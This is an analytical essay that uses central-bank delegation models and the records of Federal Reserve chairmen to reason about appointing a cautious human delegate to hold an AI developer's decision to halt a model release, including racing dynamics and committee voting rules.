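Persson and Tabellini reached a similar conclusion for contracts that cannot depend on economic shocks. Their best contract includes a squared penalty for missing the target, so it acts partly like a conservative delegate. The penalty should be heavier when the temptation to inflate varies a lot, and lighter when the bank has more unforeseen shocks to absorb. They think such contracts are more realistic because nobody can verify the relevant shocks directly. Estimating them requires an economic model, and economists disagree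 about which one to use.

Svensson found another case, in which a rise in unemployment persists into later years. The temptation to inflate then changes with the state of the economy, so a constant inflation target removes only the average bias. A target that varies with the economy removes the rest but leaves inflation too unstable. Giving that varying target to a weight-conservative central bank also fixes the instability.

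### The appointer's own temptation

All of these arrangements depend on the government leaving the delegate in place or enforcing the contract after wages are fixed, which is when it would like to create surprise inflation. It could dismiss the conservative banker, quietly waive the penalty, or raise the inflation target. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), writing that contracts do not overcome time inconsistency but "merely relocate it".

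*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* also disputed the assumption that a central bank free to choose inflation will always produce too much. In it, McCallum argued that a bank can respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low by not pursuing a gain it knows is illusory. If he is right, a sensible banker may not need a special contract, but still needs to be able to keep the job when the government would prefer someone more compliant.

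Defenders of delegation replied that dismissing someone is harder than breaking a promise. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, quotes Alberto Alesina making this point about a conservative central banker. He also quotes Persson and Tabellini, who argued in 1997, much as Rogoff had, that the government only has to be deterred from changing the institution for as long as existing wage contracts last. The deterrent could be a loss of reputation. Adam Posen was more doubtful about legal independence, arguing that it holds only if a coalition in society, in practice the financial community, is committed to defending it. Rotondi notes that Posen's evidence is controversial.

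Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the cost of changing the appointment into the model. The following account uses Rotondi's version of the equations. The government announces a penalty for inflation, as in Walsh's contract, and people form their expectations. The government may then change the penalty before the bank acts, at a cost of ½φ times the square of the change. The letter φ measures how much the government dislikes reneging. Average inflation comes out as

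π = λk/(1 + φ(1 + λ)²)

With λ = k = 1, inflation is 1 if reneging costs nothing, 0.71 if φ is 0.1, 0.20 if φ is 1 and 0.02 if φ is 10. The bias disappears only if φ is infinite. When φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 1.2 and everyone correctly expects it to enforce only 0.8. Without shocks, society's loss, including the cost of the broken promise, is 0.6, compared with 1.0 without delegation and 0.5 with a perfectly kept promise. McCallum's objection is logically correct, but in this example most of the gain from delegation remains.

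The case for delegation is weaker when a government cares about its reputation, because delegation can make the consequences of breaking a promise of zero inflation milder, and so make the promise harder to sustain. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government keeps its promise, but expect high inflation for a year after a surprise. Without delegation, a surprise gains the government 0.25 this year and loses it 0.5 next year, so it keeps its promise if it gives next year at least half as much weight as this one. Delegation with φ = 1 cuts the gain to 0.083 but cuts the later loss even more, to 0.1, so the government has to give next year at least 83% as much weight to keep its promise.

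Jensen concluded that delegation can improve a poor outcome but cannot make the ideal policy more credible. Other economists reached different conclusions by changing the assumptions about who has a reputation and what the public sees. Rotondi assumed that the central banker also cares about building a reputation and considers it when setting inflation, in which case a high but finite cost of reneging could be enough. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* found that suitable announced and actual penalties could sustain zero inflation in some impatient economies where direct government control could not.

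Whether delegation helps also depends on whether people can see its terms. In papers that Rotondi discusses, Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine, and separately Herrendorf, assumed that people cannot monitor monetary policy perfectly but can see the terms on which the government delegates it. People can then tell if the government tampers with the delegate, so delegation helps. Jensen objected that these results come from assuming the tampering is visible. That seems a fair description of the mathematics, but in practice an appointer can make secret changes harder by publishing the contract and the reasons for any dismissal. A private promise to look after a cooperative banker later would remain hard to detect.

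### Pressure without dismissal

A government can also keep a strict central banker but press them to lower interest rates. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, explain why a politician might do this even after choosing to appoint an inflation hawk. In their model, politicians want to win elections. A hawk promises low inflation if a mediocre government stays in office, and does little to protect voters from the economic mistakes of an untried challenger. Both effects help the incumbent, who therefore wants the strictest possible banker, stricter than would be best for society.

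Just before an election, however, the incumbent would like to create a secret burst of inflation, which would lower unemployment and make the incumbent look competent. Dziuda and Pflueger give the example of Ronald Reagan, who publicly supported Paul Volcker as Federal Reserve chairman while his team pressed Volcker not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterms. They found that leaders in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998 were more likely to win re-election where the central bank had a stronger mandate for stable prices. They caution that this does not establish cause and effect.

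Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, examined what a central bank can promise when nobody outside can enforce the promise or measure the pressure on the bank. The best sustainable arrangement is a cap on inflation. People expect low inflation as long as the bank respects the cap, but if it breaks the cap, they expect high inflation for a while, and that prospect deters the bank. The bank may still break the cap under extreme pressure. Halac and Yared found that such breaches can be part of the best arrangement if extreme pressure is rare, because a tight cap lowers inflation in all the other years.

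In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model, a stricter appointee can make up for weak independence, meaning limited freedom from the appointer's pressure and control over pay and dismissal. But the required strictness rises quickly as independence falls. In the earlier example, a fully independent delegate should weigh inflation about 3.2 times as heavily as society does. A delegate with a quarter of the say would need to weigh it about 10 times as heavily, and one with a tenth of the say about 23 times.

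This substitution stops working if the government can overrule the delegate with little penalty. In the override example, replacing the delegate whose λ' is 0.31 with one who ignores output lowers average inflation from 0.37 to 0.22 when the penalty for overriding is 0.25. When the penalty is 0.04, average inflation is about 0.7 under either delegate. Both have to set a rate the government will just tolerate, so the government gains almost nothing from appointing the stricter one.

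### Imitating caution

A government can also pick the wrong person. David Backus and John Driffill showed in 1985 that a central banker who is not conservative may act conservatively for a time. Mihov and Sibert call the two types by their usual names, hawks and doves. Hawks always choose zero inflation, while doves would like to surprise people with inflation. The public cannot tell which type the central banker is.

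A simplified version of the model shows why a dove might wait. Suppose the banker serves two terms, each point of surprise inflation brings a benefit of 1, and inflation does harm equal to half its square. If people expect no inflation, a dove who sets it at 1 in the first term gains 0.5 overall. But this reveals that the banker is a dove, so people will expect inflation of 1 in the second term and it will no longer surprise them.

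If 60% of candidates are hawks and the dove imitates them, people will expect inflation of 0.4 in the second term. The good reputation is then worth 0.6, or 0.54 if the dove discounts the second term by a tenth. Inflating immediately is worth 0.5, so the dove keeps inflation at zero in the first term and raises it to 1 in the second.

If only 30% of candidates are hawks, imitating a hawk is less convincing, and about a third of the doves do it. After a first term without inflation, the public should raise its estimate that the banker is a hawk from 30% to about 56%. Low inflation is only weak evidence that a banker is conservative when doves also have a reason to keep it low.

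A crisis is more revealing, because if a shock doubles the benefit of surprise inflation, a dove can gain 2 by inflating at once and the reputation is no longer worth protecting. An appointer who studies a candidate's past decisions should therefore give most weight to those made when caution meant giving up a lot. Even then, a candidate may look less flexible than they are. Mihov and Sibert mention models in which real hawks are stricter than they would like to be, so that nobody mistakes them for doves.

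Mihov and Sibert tried to make use of imitation in their model of a central bank, which has a two-member committee. Members serve overlapping two-term appointments and vote publicly. The newer member always has a reputation to build, so even a dove has some reason to vote for low inflation when shocks are small. When the members disagree, they set inflation at about 29% of what the dove wants. A dove in the second term votes for inflation whatever the shock, and a new dove is more likely to vote for it after a large shock.

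Under a wide range of assumptions, this committee does better than either a strict zero-inflation rule or a single dove. It has no emergency clause for the government to abuse, and the government does not need to know its appointees' preferences. However, the government must leave the members in office for both terms. Doves who expected to be dismissed after the first term would inflate immediately, because they would have no second term in which to use their reputation.

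## What carries over from inflation to a decision to halt

Rogoff's central banker helps society only by changing what people expect. A halt prevents harm directly, whether or not anyone expected it, so the case for a cautious delegate at an AI developer needs its own model. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are not estimates.

### When to halt

A developer has finished a model and must either release it or halt. Release causes damage D = 1,000 with probability p. A halt costs society c = 20, because people go without whatever the model would have done for them. Society is better off with a halt when the expected damage is larger than that cost:

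pD > c, or p > c/D = 2%

Society's halt threshold, the estimated probability of serious harm above which it would halt, is therefore 2%.

Halting costs the developer another b = 60, because customers and investors go to its rivals. Society doesn't count this loss, since the rivals gain roughly what the developer gives up. The developer does count it, and halts only when

pD > c + b, or p > (c + b)/D = 8%

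At an estimated risk of 5%, the developer releases a model that society would rather it held back. This assumes, fairly generously, that the developer cares about the damage as much as everyone else does. A developer that counted only half of the damage would not halt until the risk passed 16%.

Now suppose the developer hands the decision to a delegate who feels the same competitive pressure but weighs harm w times as heavily. The delegate halts when

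p > (c + b)/(wD)

With w = 4 the threshold is 2%, the same as society's. The extra dislike of harm cancels the competitive pressure completely.

### What the extra caution costs

The two cancel only for these values of b and c. If rivals are far behind, b is zero and the developer would have made the right choice unaided. Delay can also harm society, for example if hospitals under cyberattack need the new model to find flaws in their software. In the table, c is 100 in that case.

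| Situation | Society's threshold | Developer | Delegate who weighs harm four times as heavily | Ordinary delegate who does not feel b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race (c = 20, b = 60) | 2% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| No close rival (c = 20, b = 0) | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Costly delay (c = 100, b = 60) | 10% | 16% | 4% | 10% |

The strict delegate is too strict in the second and third situations. Suppose the estimated risk is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20%. A threshold that is wrong by a gap of g, written as a decimal, then causes an average loss to society of 2,500g² per decision. The developer's gap of six percentage points in a close race causes a loss of 9, while the delegate's gap of 1.5 points when there is no close rival causes a loss of only about 0.6. But when delay is very harmful, the delegate's threshold is also off by six points, in the opposite direction from the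 developer's, and the loss is again 9.

If a quarter of decisions involve costly delay and the rest are close races, the best weight is about 2.2. The average loss is then just under 1 per decision, compared with 2.25 for the delegate with a weight of 4 and 9 for the developer. Rogoff's argument for some extra caution, but not too much, therefore also applies to halt decisions.

The last column shows the best result. A delegate with ordinary views and no stake in the developer's sales halts exactly when society would in all three situations. Insulation can therefore replace extra caution, and partial insulation reduces how much is needed, as it does for central bankers. In the close race, a delegate who feels half the competitive pressure needs a weight of 2.5 instead of 4, and one who feels a quarter of it needs 1.75.

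Insulation is difficult because the delegate must be free of b but still know c, the loss from a delay, and the people who understand that loss are often the ones selling the product. An insulated delegate who failed to notice that c had risen from 20 to 100 would keep halting at 2% when society's threshold was 10%. The loss from that error is 16 per decision, more than from any other error in the example.

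### Why a developer would give up the decision

In Rogoff's model, society appoints the central banker, whereas an AI developer usually appoints the person who holds its halt decision. It is unclear why a developer would want a delegate stricter than itself.

An AI developer's leaders may expect their own judgement to get worse under pressure. Before the race becomes close, they agree with society that 2% is the right threshold, but they know they will later find reasons to prefer 8%. This is closer to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast than to Kydland and Prescott's problem, in which nobody's preferences change. Appointing a delegate helps such leaders even if no outsider knows about it.

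Alternatively, the developer may count its competitive losses from the start. In a close race, a delegate who halts at a 2% risk then leaves the developer's own interests worse off by an average of 9 per decision. The developer will accept this only if a reputation for halting at 2% brings benefits worth more than 9, such as better recruits, the goodwill of officials or more cautious rivals. This version does have the time inconsistency of the inflation problem. Once the developer has the benefits and a model with a 5% risk is ready, it loses 80 by halting and an expected 50 by releasing, so it would like to overrule the delegate. Like Rogoff's government, the developer also needs outsiders to know about the appointment and believe in it.

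### Caring more about harm or expecting it more often

Two candidates can halt at the same developer estimate of risk for different reasons. Suppose Ana weighs harm four times as heavily as the developer does. Ben weighs it no more heavily than the developer does, but thinks the risk is four times as high as the developer estimates. If the developer puts the risk of a new model at 3%, both candidates would halt in a close race. Ana would halt because 3% is above her threshold of 2%, and Ben would halt because his own estimate is 12%, which is above his threshold of 8%.

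After several months of testing, everyone agrees that the risk is 5%. Ana still halts, but Ben now releases the model, because he had differed from the developer only in estimating a higher risk.

Only Ana is conservative in Rogoff's sense. Her estimate of the risk, like anyone's, should change with the evidence, but no test result can show that she cares too much about harm. If Ben keeps multiplying everyone else's estimate by four regardless of the test results, he is either mistaken or knows something he cannot share.

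This matters for selection because the two are hard to tell apart from their public statements, which usually just say that AI is dangerous. An appointer could ask each candidate what they would do if everyone agreed on a risk of 5%, and what evidence would change their estimate. Simply picking the most alarmed of ten candidates is a poor method. The highest of ten estimates is likely to be too high, even if the average is about right. (Ben may still be a valuable adviser. If his estimate rests on something the developer has overlooked, the developer should want to hear it, whoever makes the decision.)

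Outsiders can make the same mistake when they interpret a halt. If Ana stops a release, they learn that she puts the risk above 2%, but they may wrongly conclude that she thinks a disaster is likely.

### How rivals respond

A delegate's known character can change what other people do, as the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He pointed out that a business that hands its unpaid debts to a collection agency no longer has to listen to the debtors' pleas, and that a government can make a threat believable by giving the decision to a commander whose motives are known.

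In his worked example, the player who moves second gets a payoff of 1 because the opponent, who moves first, can predict the reply. If the second player irrevocably gives the move to someone with different preferences, the opponent has to choose differently, and the second player gets 5. Even after paying the new decision-maker 2, the second player keeps 3.

Schelling's examples mostly concern delegates who are bolder than the person appointing them. His paper *The Art of Commitment* describes proposals to put nuclear weapons at the disposal of German troops, on the grounds that Soviet leaders knew the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them. Appointing a cautious delegate makes restraint believable in the same way.

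Whether believable restraint is an advantage depends on how rivals respond. Economists have studied this for ordinary companies, starting with John Vickers in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what instructions a profit-seeking owner should give a manager who competes with another firm's manager. Their formulas give the following results for two firms with equal costs when profit per unit is 30 minus the firms' combined output.

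- When both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100.
- When one owner openly rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, that manager makes 15 units. The rival cuts back to 7.5. The first firm earns 112.5 and the rival about 56.
- When both owners reward sales, each firm makes 12 units and earns only 72.

When firms compete over quantity, an aggressive manager raises profit because the rival responds by producing less, while a restrained manager would lose ground because the rival would produce more. When firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, each owner instead wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will respond by raising its own. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes competition over quantity fiercer and competition over price more like collusion.

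A cautious delegate at an AI developer therefore helps if rivals respond by being cautious too, but can backfire if they speed up to take the developer's place.

The best-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has a hopeful result. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. At full "enmity", it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

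When two teams are at full enmity, have capabilities between 0 and 1, and don't know their own or each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors did not include delegates in their model, but one can be added. Suppose one of the two teams hands the choice to someone who insists on a safety level of 1. The next table shows the rival's best reply.

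| Arrangement | Team's safety level | Rival's safety level | Team's chance of winning | Value to the team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Cautious delegate, known to the rival | 1.00 | 0.82 | 33% | 0.33 | 12% |
| Cautious delegate, unknown to the rival | 1.00 | 0.50 | 13% | 0.13 | 44% |

After appointing a cautious delegate, the team wins less often but is better off, because its wins are always safe and the rival, now facing a slower opponent, takes more precautions too. If the rival does not know about the delegate, it keeps skipping precautions, and the team gets half of what it would have had without the delegate.

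Fershtman and Judd also assumed that each manager knows the other's incentives, and noted that owners would want those incentives known. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts rivals cannot see do not work as commitments if everyone knows that a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the employer and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The conclusion can change when these conditions fail. A delegate chosen for unusual preferences may well break the second condition, but rivals still need a way to learn those preferences. A developer that wants to influence rivals should publish the appointment, its terms and the delegate's record.

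### When the rival does not slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* models a single race in which nobody can react partway through, but real developers watch each other for years. To allow for this in the halt model, let f be the danger that a halt removes once rivals have responded, divided by the danger from the halting developer's own model. Society's threshold becomes c/(fD). If rivals carry on and half of the danger remains, f is 0.5 and the threshold is 4%. If they halt too, f may be 2, because the halt also removes the danger from their models, and the threshold falls to 1%.

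When f is zero, no risk is high enough to justify a halt, and extra caution makes no difference because four times zero is still zero. If the rival speeds up and is less careful, f could even be negative. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its unconditional pledge.

A delegate who dislikes catastrophes in general will take f into account. One who mainly dislikes being responsible for a catastrophe may ignore it and halt at 2%, even if a reckless rival then takes over the market. Both would look conservative in an interview, so an appointer needs to know which harm a candidate dislikes, a complication that Rogoff's government did not face with inflation.

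Recent models differ on how likely rivals are to reciprocate, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about risk and visibility. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is high, they can, and a race between them is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either a safe pace or a race is possible.

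One of their examples falls in this middle range. Two equally capable firms that keep to the safe pace each receive a value of 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But a firm cannot reach the better outcome by slowing down on its own. Against a rival that never slows, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A delegate who also counted harm to outsiders might accept this loss of only about 1.5%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take society's losses into account.

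They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that embedded outside evaluators could help by shortening the time before the rival finds out. A delegate who controls only public releases would not reassure a rival worried about secret training.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which firms cannot reverse a decision to stop. If the firms can barely observe each other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because each would learn of the other's halt too late to respond. Better monitoring removes those equilibria, although each firm would still prefer to stop second. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

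Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. The conclusions differ because a team in a single race that learns it is only just ahead has a reason to cut corners, whereas a firm in a long race can use information to reciprocate a rival's restraint. For a developer with a cautious delegate, this suggests making the halts and the halt rules visible, and thinking harder before publishing how close the race is.

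In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a certain market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though its expected value is negative. Commitment devices, which would include a binding delegation, improve welfare in some of the environments they studied but not all. They also showed that spreading the same resources over more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. One firm's cautious delegate therefore probably has less influence when there are many firms.

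*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the best predictor of a participant's unsafe choice was the opponent's previous action. A participant's position in the race also mattered, and substantial personal risk did not stop people from choosing the unsafe option. These results are encouraging for a cautious leader whose rival copies it, but less so for one whose rival is behind and desperate. They come from a stylised game, though, and a developer's board has far more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

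The level of risk may determine which kind of rival is common. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an evolutionary model of the same sort of race, in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk of a setback for the winner is 10%, the most common strategy is to be unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safely and then copy. A delegate known to be cautious would not influence the first kind of rival, could lead the second to cooperate after an unsafe start, and would get immediate cooperation from the third.

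Developers have copied each other's safety frameworks, but publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than matching a six-week halt, so that copying is weak evidence of what they would do in a close race.

### One cautious vote among five

Companies usually give important decisions to committees, and the voting rule can matter more than the members. Suppose five people have halt thresholds of 2%, 6%, 8%, 8% and 10%, and a halt needs three votes. At a risk of 7%, only the first two vote to halt. The committee doesn't halt until the risk passes 8%, which is the developer's own threshold, even though one member would halt at 2%.

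| Members' thresholds | Three votes needed to halt | Two votes needed | Any member can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 10% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| 1%, 2%, 6%, 8%, 8% (a 1% member replaces the 10% member) | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 10% (the 2% member becomes stricter) | 8% | 6% | 0.5% |

Under majority rule, making the most cautious member stricter does not change the committee's decisions. Replacing the least cautious member with a cautious one lowers the threshold from 8% to 6%, because it changes which member is in the middle. A developer could therefore appoint a famous critic of AI to a committee without changing the outcome of any vote. Anyone judging such a committee should look at the middle member and at who leaves when a cautious person joins.

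If any member can halt, the committee adopts the lowest threshold among its members, so one cautious appointment is enough to make it cautious. But it also halts whenever any member wrongly judges a model too dangerous to release. Suppose there are five members, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe enough to release. For a safe model, the chance of a needless halt is about 41% if one vote is enough to halt and below 1% if three are needed. For a dangerous model, the committee would fail to halt about once in 100,000 decisions if one vote is enough and almost 1% of the time if three are needed.

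In practice, the members would probably read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the difference between the rules is smaller. Requiring two votes to halt is a reasonable compromise if the harm is much worse than a delay, because one person's error can't stop a release but a cautious minority still has some power.

### Judging a halt afterwards

A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month. The public therefore has many chances to find out whether a supposedly conservative banker really is one.

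Halt decisions are much rarer than interest-rate decisions, and most reveal little about how cautious the delegate is. A delegate who halts above a 2% risk and one who halts above 8% would both release a model with a 1% risk and halt one with a 15% risk. They would disagree only about models with risks between 2% and 8%. If a developer makes four release decisions a year and one in ten falls in that range, outsiders see an informative case about once every two and a half years. A delegate who is only imitating caution could therefore serve a full term without ever having to halt a model they would rather release.

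Even an informative case is hard to judge, because nobody can observe a harm that a halt averted. If the delegate halts a model with a 4% risk in the close-race example, society loses 20 but avoids an expected loss of 40, so the halt is the right decision. Yet there was a 96% chance that the model would have done no harm, and critics can point to the lost revenue and the customers who went to a rival.

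Later experience does not settle the argument either. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model and nothing goes wrong, someone who was evenly divided between the delegate's estimate of a 4% risk and a critic's estimate of zero should still give the delegate's estimate a probability of 49%. If the risk were 4% each time, it would take about 73 such releases in a row for the chance of a clean record to fall to one in twenty.

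An appointer who judges delegates by what happened after each decision will tend to keep reckless ones until something goes badly wrong. A delegate who releases a model with a 4% risk will usually have a success to show for it, while one who halts the release can show only what halting cost.

An appointer could borrow Svensson's idea of judging forecasts instead of outcomes. Before each decision, the delegate would record the estimated risk, the evidence for it and the expected losses from delay. Outside experts could review this record to catch careless reasoning and check smaller predictions, such as whether the model would pass a particular test. But they would find it very hard to tell whether the risk had really been 4% or 1%, and in a close race that difference determines whether the halt was right.

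## Central bankers chosen for their dislike of inflation

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has kept detailed records of its policy debates since the 1930s, so researchers can check whether people who promised to be strict about inflation were strict in office. This is much harder to check for halt decisions. Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker both described inflation as a serious danger before they became chairman. Burns then presided over high inflation for most of the 1970s, while Volcker ended it but caused a deep recession.

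The president nominates the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors, and the Senate confirms them for terms of up to 14 years. One governor serves as chair for four years at a time. The governors and the heads of five regional Fed banks are the voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main interest rate.

### Volcker's recession

President Jimmy Carter appointed Volcker in August 1979. The table gives official figures for his first three years. The Fed influences the economy by raising or lowering the federal funds rate, which is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight.

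| Month | Inflation over the previous year | Federal funds rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | 11.8% | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| March 1980 | 14.8% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| June 1981 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 7.5% |
| December 1982 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 10.8% |

Unemployment was at its highest since the Second World War. Volcker had more or less warned the Senate about this at his confirmation hearing. When a senator asked him about a study that put "a terrific price" on reducing inflation through monetary policy, he answered that he saw no substitute for monetary discipline (Romer and Romer 2003, *Choosing the Federal Reserve Chair*).

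Volcker's appointment did little to lower expected inflation immediately, although Rogoff's argument depends on such a fall. The economist N. Gregory Mankiw compared the inflation forecast by the president's economic advisers for the five years from 1981 with actual inflation. He concluded from the gap that Volcker's policy was "not credible even to the Administration that had appointed Volcker", as reported in the conference volume *Goals, Guidelines, and Constraints Facing Monetary Policymakers* (Fuhrer, 1994). Mankiw thought this disbelief might have contributed to the recession.

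People had some reason to be sceptical, because earlier chairmen had also promised to fight inflation, and in a 1978 speech Volcker himself had still hoped to bring down inflation and unemployment together. He had to earn his reputation by keeping interest rates high while unemployment rose. A cautious delegate at an AI developer might likewise have to carry out an expensive halt before rivals believed the delegate would do it again.

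Volcker stayed strict, and President Ronald Reagan reappointed him in 1983. But by February 1986 Reagan had also appointed four of the Board's other six governors. On 24 February those four outvoted Volcker and two colleagues to cut the discount rate, which the Fed charges banks that borrow from it. Volcker threatened to resign. The majority agreed the same day to postpone the cut, and the Fed cut the rate in March, at about the same time as the German and Japanese central banks cut theirs.

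The disagreement was partly about timing, since Volcker feared the dollar would fall sharply if the United States cut rates alone. Inflation was below 4% by then, so the four newer governors were not necessarily reckless. The episode still shows how an appointer can weaken a cautious chair without dismissing anyone, by changing who casts the deciding vote. Volcker left in August 1987, at the end of his second term as chairman.

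### Why Burns did not act

Burns looked like a safe choice when he took over in February 1970. He was a distinguished economics professor who had run the National Bureau of Economic Research and had lectured on "the perils of inflation" since the 1950s. In July 1969 he called inflation the country's most urgent immediate problem. Yet Romer and Romer estimate that the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) averaged close to zero during his first three years. Inflation passed 10% in 1974.

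Romer and Romer found no sign that Burns had stopped caring about inflation. They put most of the blame on his beliefs about the economy, which changed several times:

- In 1970 he thought that unemployment could fall to about 4% without pushing up inflation. With unemployment near 5%, he therefore saw room to cut interest rates.
- By mid-1971 inflation had not fallen as he expected, and he decided that unemployment no longer restrained it much. He blamed public-sector unions and welfare payments, among other causes, and campaigned for government controls on wages and prices.
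- In 1974 he returned to the view that a weaker economy would lower inflation. He raised interest rates while output was already falling, and inflation came down.

Someone who held the second of these beliefs would expect high interest rates to put people out of work without stopping inflation, and so would have had no reason to impose them, even if they hated inflation. Burns was like a delegate who thinks rivals will cancel out any halt (the case where f is zero in the halt model). An appointer who wants a cautious delegate therefore needs to find out whether the candidate believes halting works.

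Burns's beliefs explain only part of what he did. Policy became much looser at the end of 1976, and Romer and Romer could find no change in his thinking to account for it. They mention the journalist William Greider's suggestion that Burns wanted to be reappointed by Carter, who chose someone else. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Burton Abrams, 2006) uses White House recordings to document Nixon urging Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because Burns's beliefs at the time also supported looser policy. But he did not simply obey the White House, since he campaigned for wage and price controls against the wishes of his allies there.

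William McChesney Martin, Fed chairman from 1951 to 1970, failed in another way. He had the right views and a secure position, but he was unwilling to use his power against a majority. In the late 1950s he tightened policy soon after a recession because inflation had risen slightly above 3%. During the 1960s, economists in the administration came to believe that the country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, and most of the committee came to agree with them. Martin disagreed, but he went along with them because he thought that the committee should decide by consensus and that the Fed's independence should be limited. By the end of the decade inflation was about 6%.

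### Predicting what a central banker will do

The Romers wanted to know whether anyone could have foreseen these differences. They studied six chairmen, from Marriner Eccles in 1936 to Alan Greenspan, who was still in office when they wrote. They left out the 1940s, when the Fed was committed to supporting the price of government bonds. For each chairman, they compared the beliefs that guided policy with what he had said in speeches, articles and hearings before taking office.

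They concluded that every chairman had revealed his main beliefs before taking office. G. William Miller, who followed Burns in 1978, is the clearest case. A year earlier he had written that policy could reduce unemployment from 8% to 5.5% within two years without reviving inflation, and at his hearing he told senators that unemployment itself causes inflation. Despite these warnings and the open scepticism of several senators, the committee voted overwhelmingly to confirm him, and inflation surged.

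Biographies were a less reliable guide to how well a chairman would do. The three chairmen Romer and Romer rated most highly, Martin, Volcker and Greenspan, all had links to New York finance and a record of fairly non-partisan public service. But Burns, who had the best training in economics of the six, was among the least successful.

Six cases are very few, and the Romers already knew how each had turned out when they looked for early signs. Burns had expressed several incompatible views before his appointment. Someone who read only his work from the mid-1960s would have predicted a firm chairman, and the Romers say those writings show the fine chairman he could have been. They treat his inconsistency as the warning sign, which is reasonable but easier to see afterwards. The most telling evidence about Volcker came only at his hearing. His earlier speeches did not show that he would accept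 a very large loss of output to bring inflation down.

In a larger study, *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020) examined votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee from March 1951 to January 2014. They calculated the inflation forecast each member would make by learning from the inflation of their own lifetime, with more weight on recent years. Members who had lived through higher inflation should then expect more of it.

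The calculated forecasts helped to predict how members voted. When a member's forecast was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between members at the same meeting), the member was about a third more likely to cast a hawkish dissent, a vote for tighter policy than the committee chose, and about a third less likely to dissent for looser policy. Because dissents are rare, the effect is modest in absolute terms. If 3% of votes were hawkish dissents, for example, the figure would rise to about 4%.

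Votes understate the disagreement because members are reluctant to dissent formally. In their own inflation forecasts, available from 1992, members gave at least 37% weight to what their personal experience implied. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that a committee relying only on staff forecasts would have set interest rates half a percentage point to one percentage point lower in the 2000s, though they call this a rough calculation that ignores how the economy would have responded.

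Malmendier and colleagues think that experience works mainly by changing what people expect, though they doubt that anyone can fully separate this from a change in how much people care about inflation. If they are right, central bankers who remember high inflation mostly resemble Ben in the halt model, who thinks the harm is more likely, rather than Ana, who cares more about it. An AI developer can make only limited use of the finding, because no candidate has lived through an AI catastrophe, although some have dealt with serious incidents.

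Central bankers' careers matter as well. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, Christopher Adolph (2013) used evidence from dozens of central banks in rich and developing countries to show that central bankers with a background in private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those from government departments. Professional habits or ambition could explain this. Central bankers may keep inflation low because they hope for a job at a commercial bank, or please the government because they hope to become ministers. In Adolph's account, governments understand this and choose people whose careers suit their policy, so a legally independent central bank can still reflect the preferences of whoever appointed its leaders.

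The corresponding career incentive in AI would often discourage caution. A delegate who hopes to work later for an AI company or an investment fund has a reason to avoid a reputation for blocking releases. An appointer could favour people near the end of their careers, or pay delegates to stay out of the industry for some years after they leave the post.

### Legal independence and the turnover of governors

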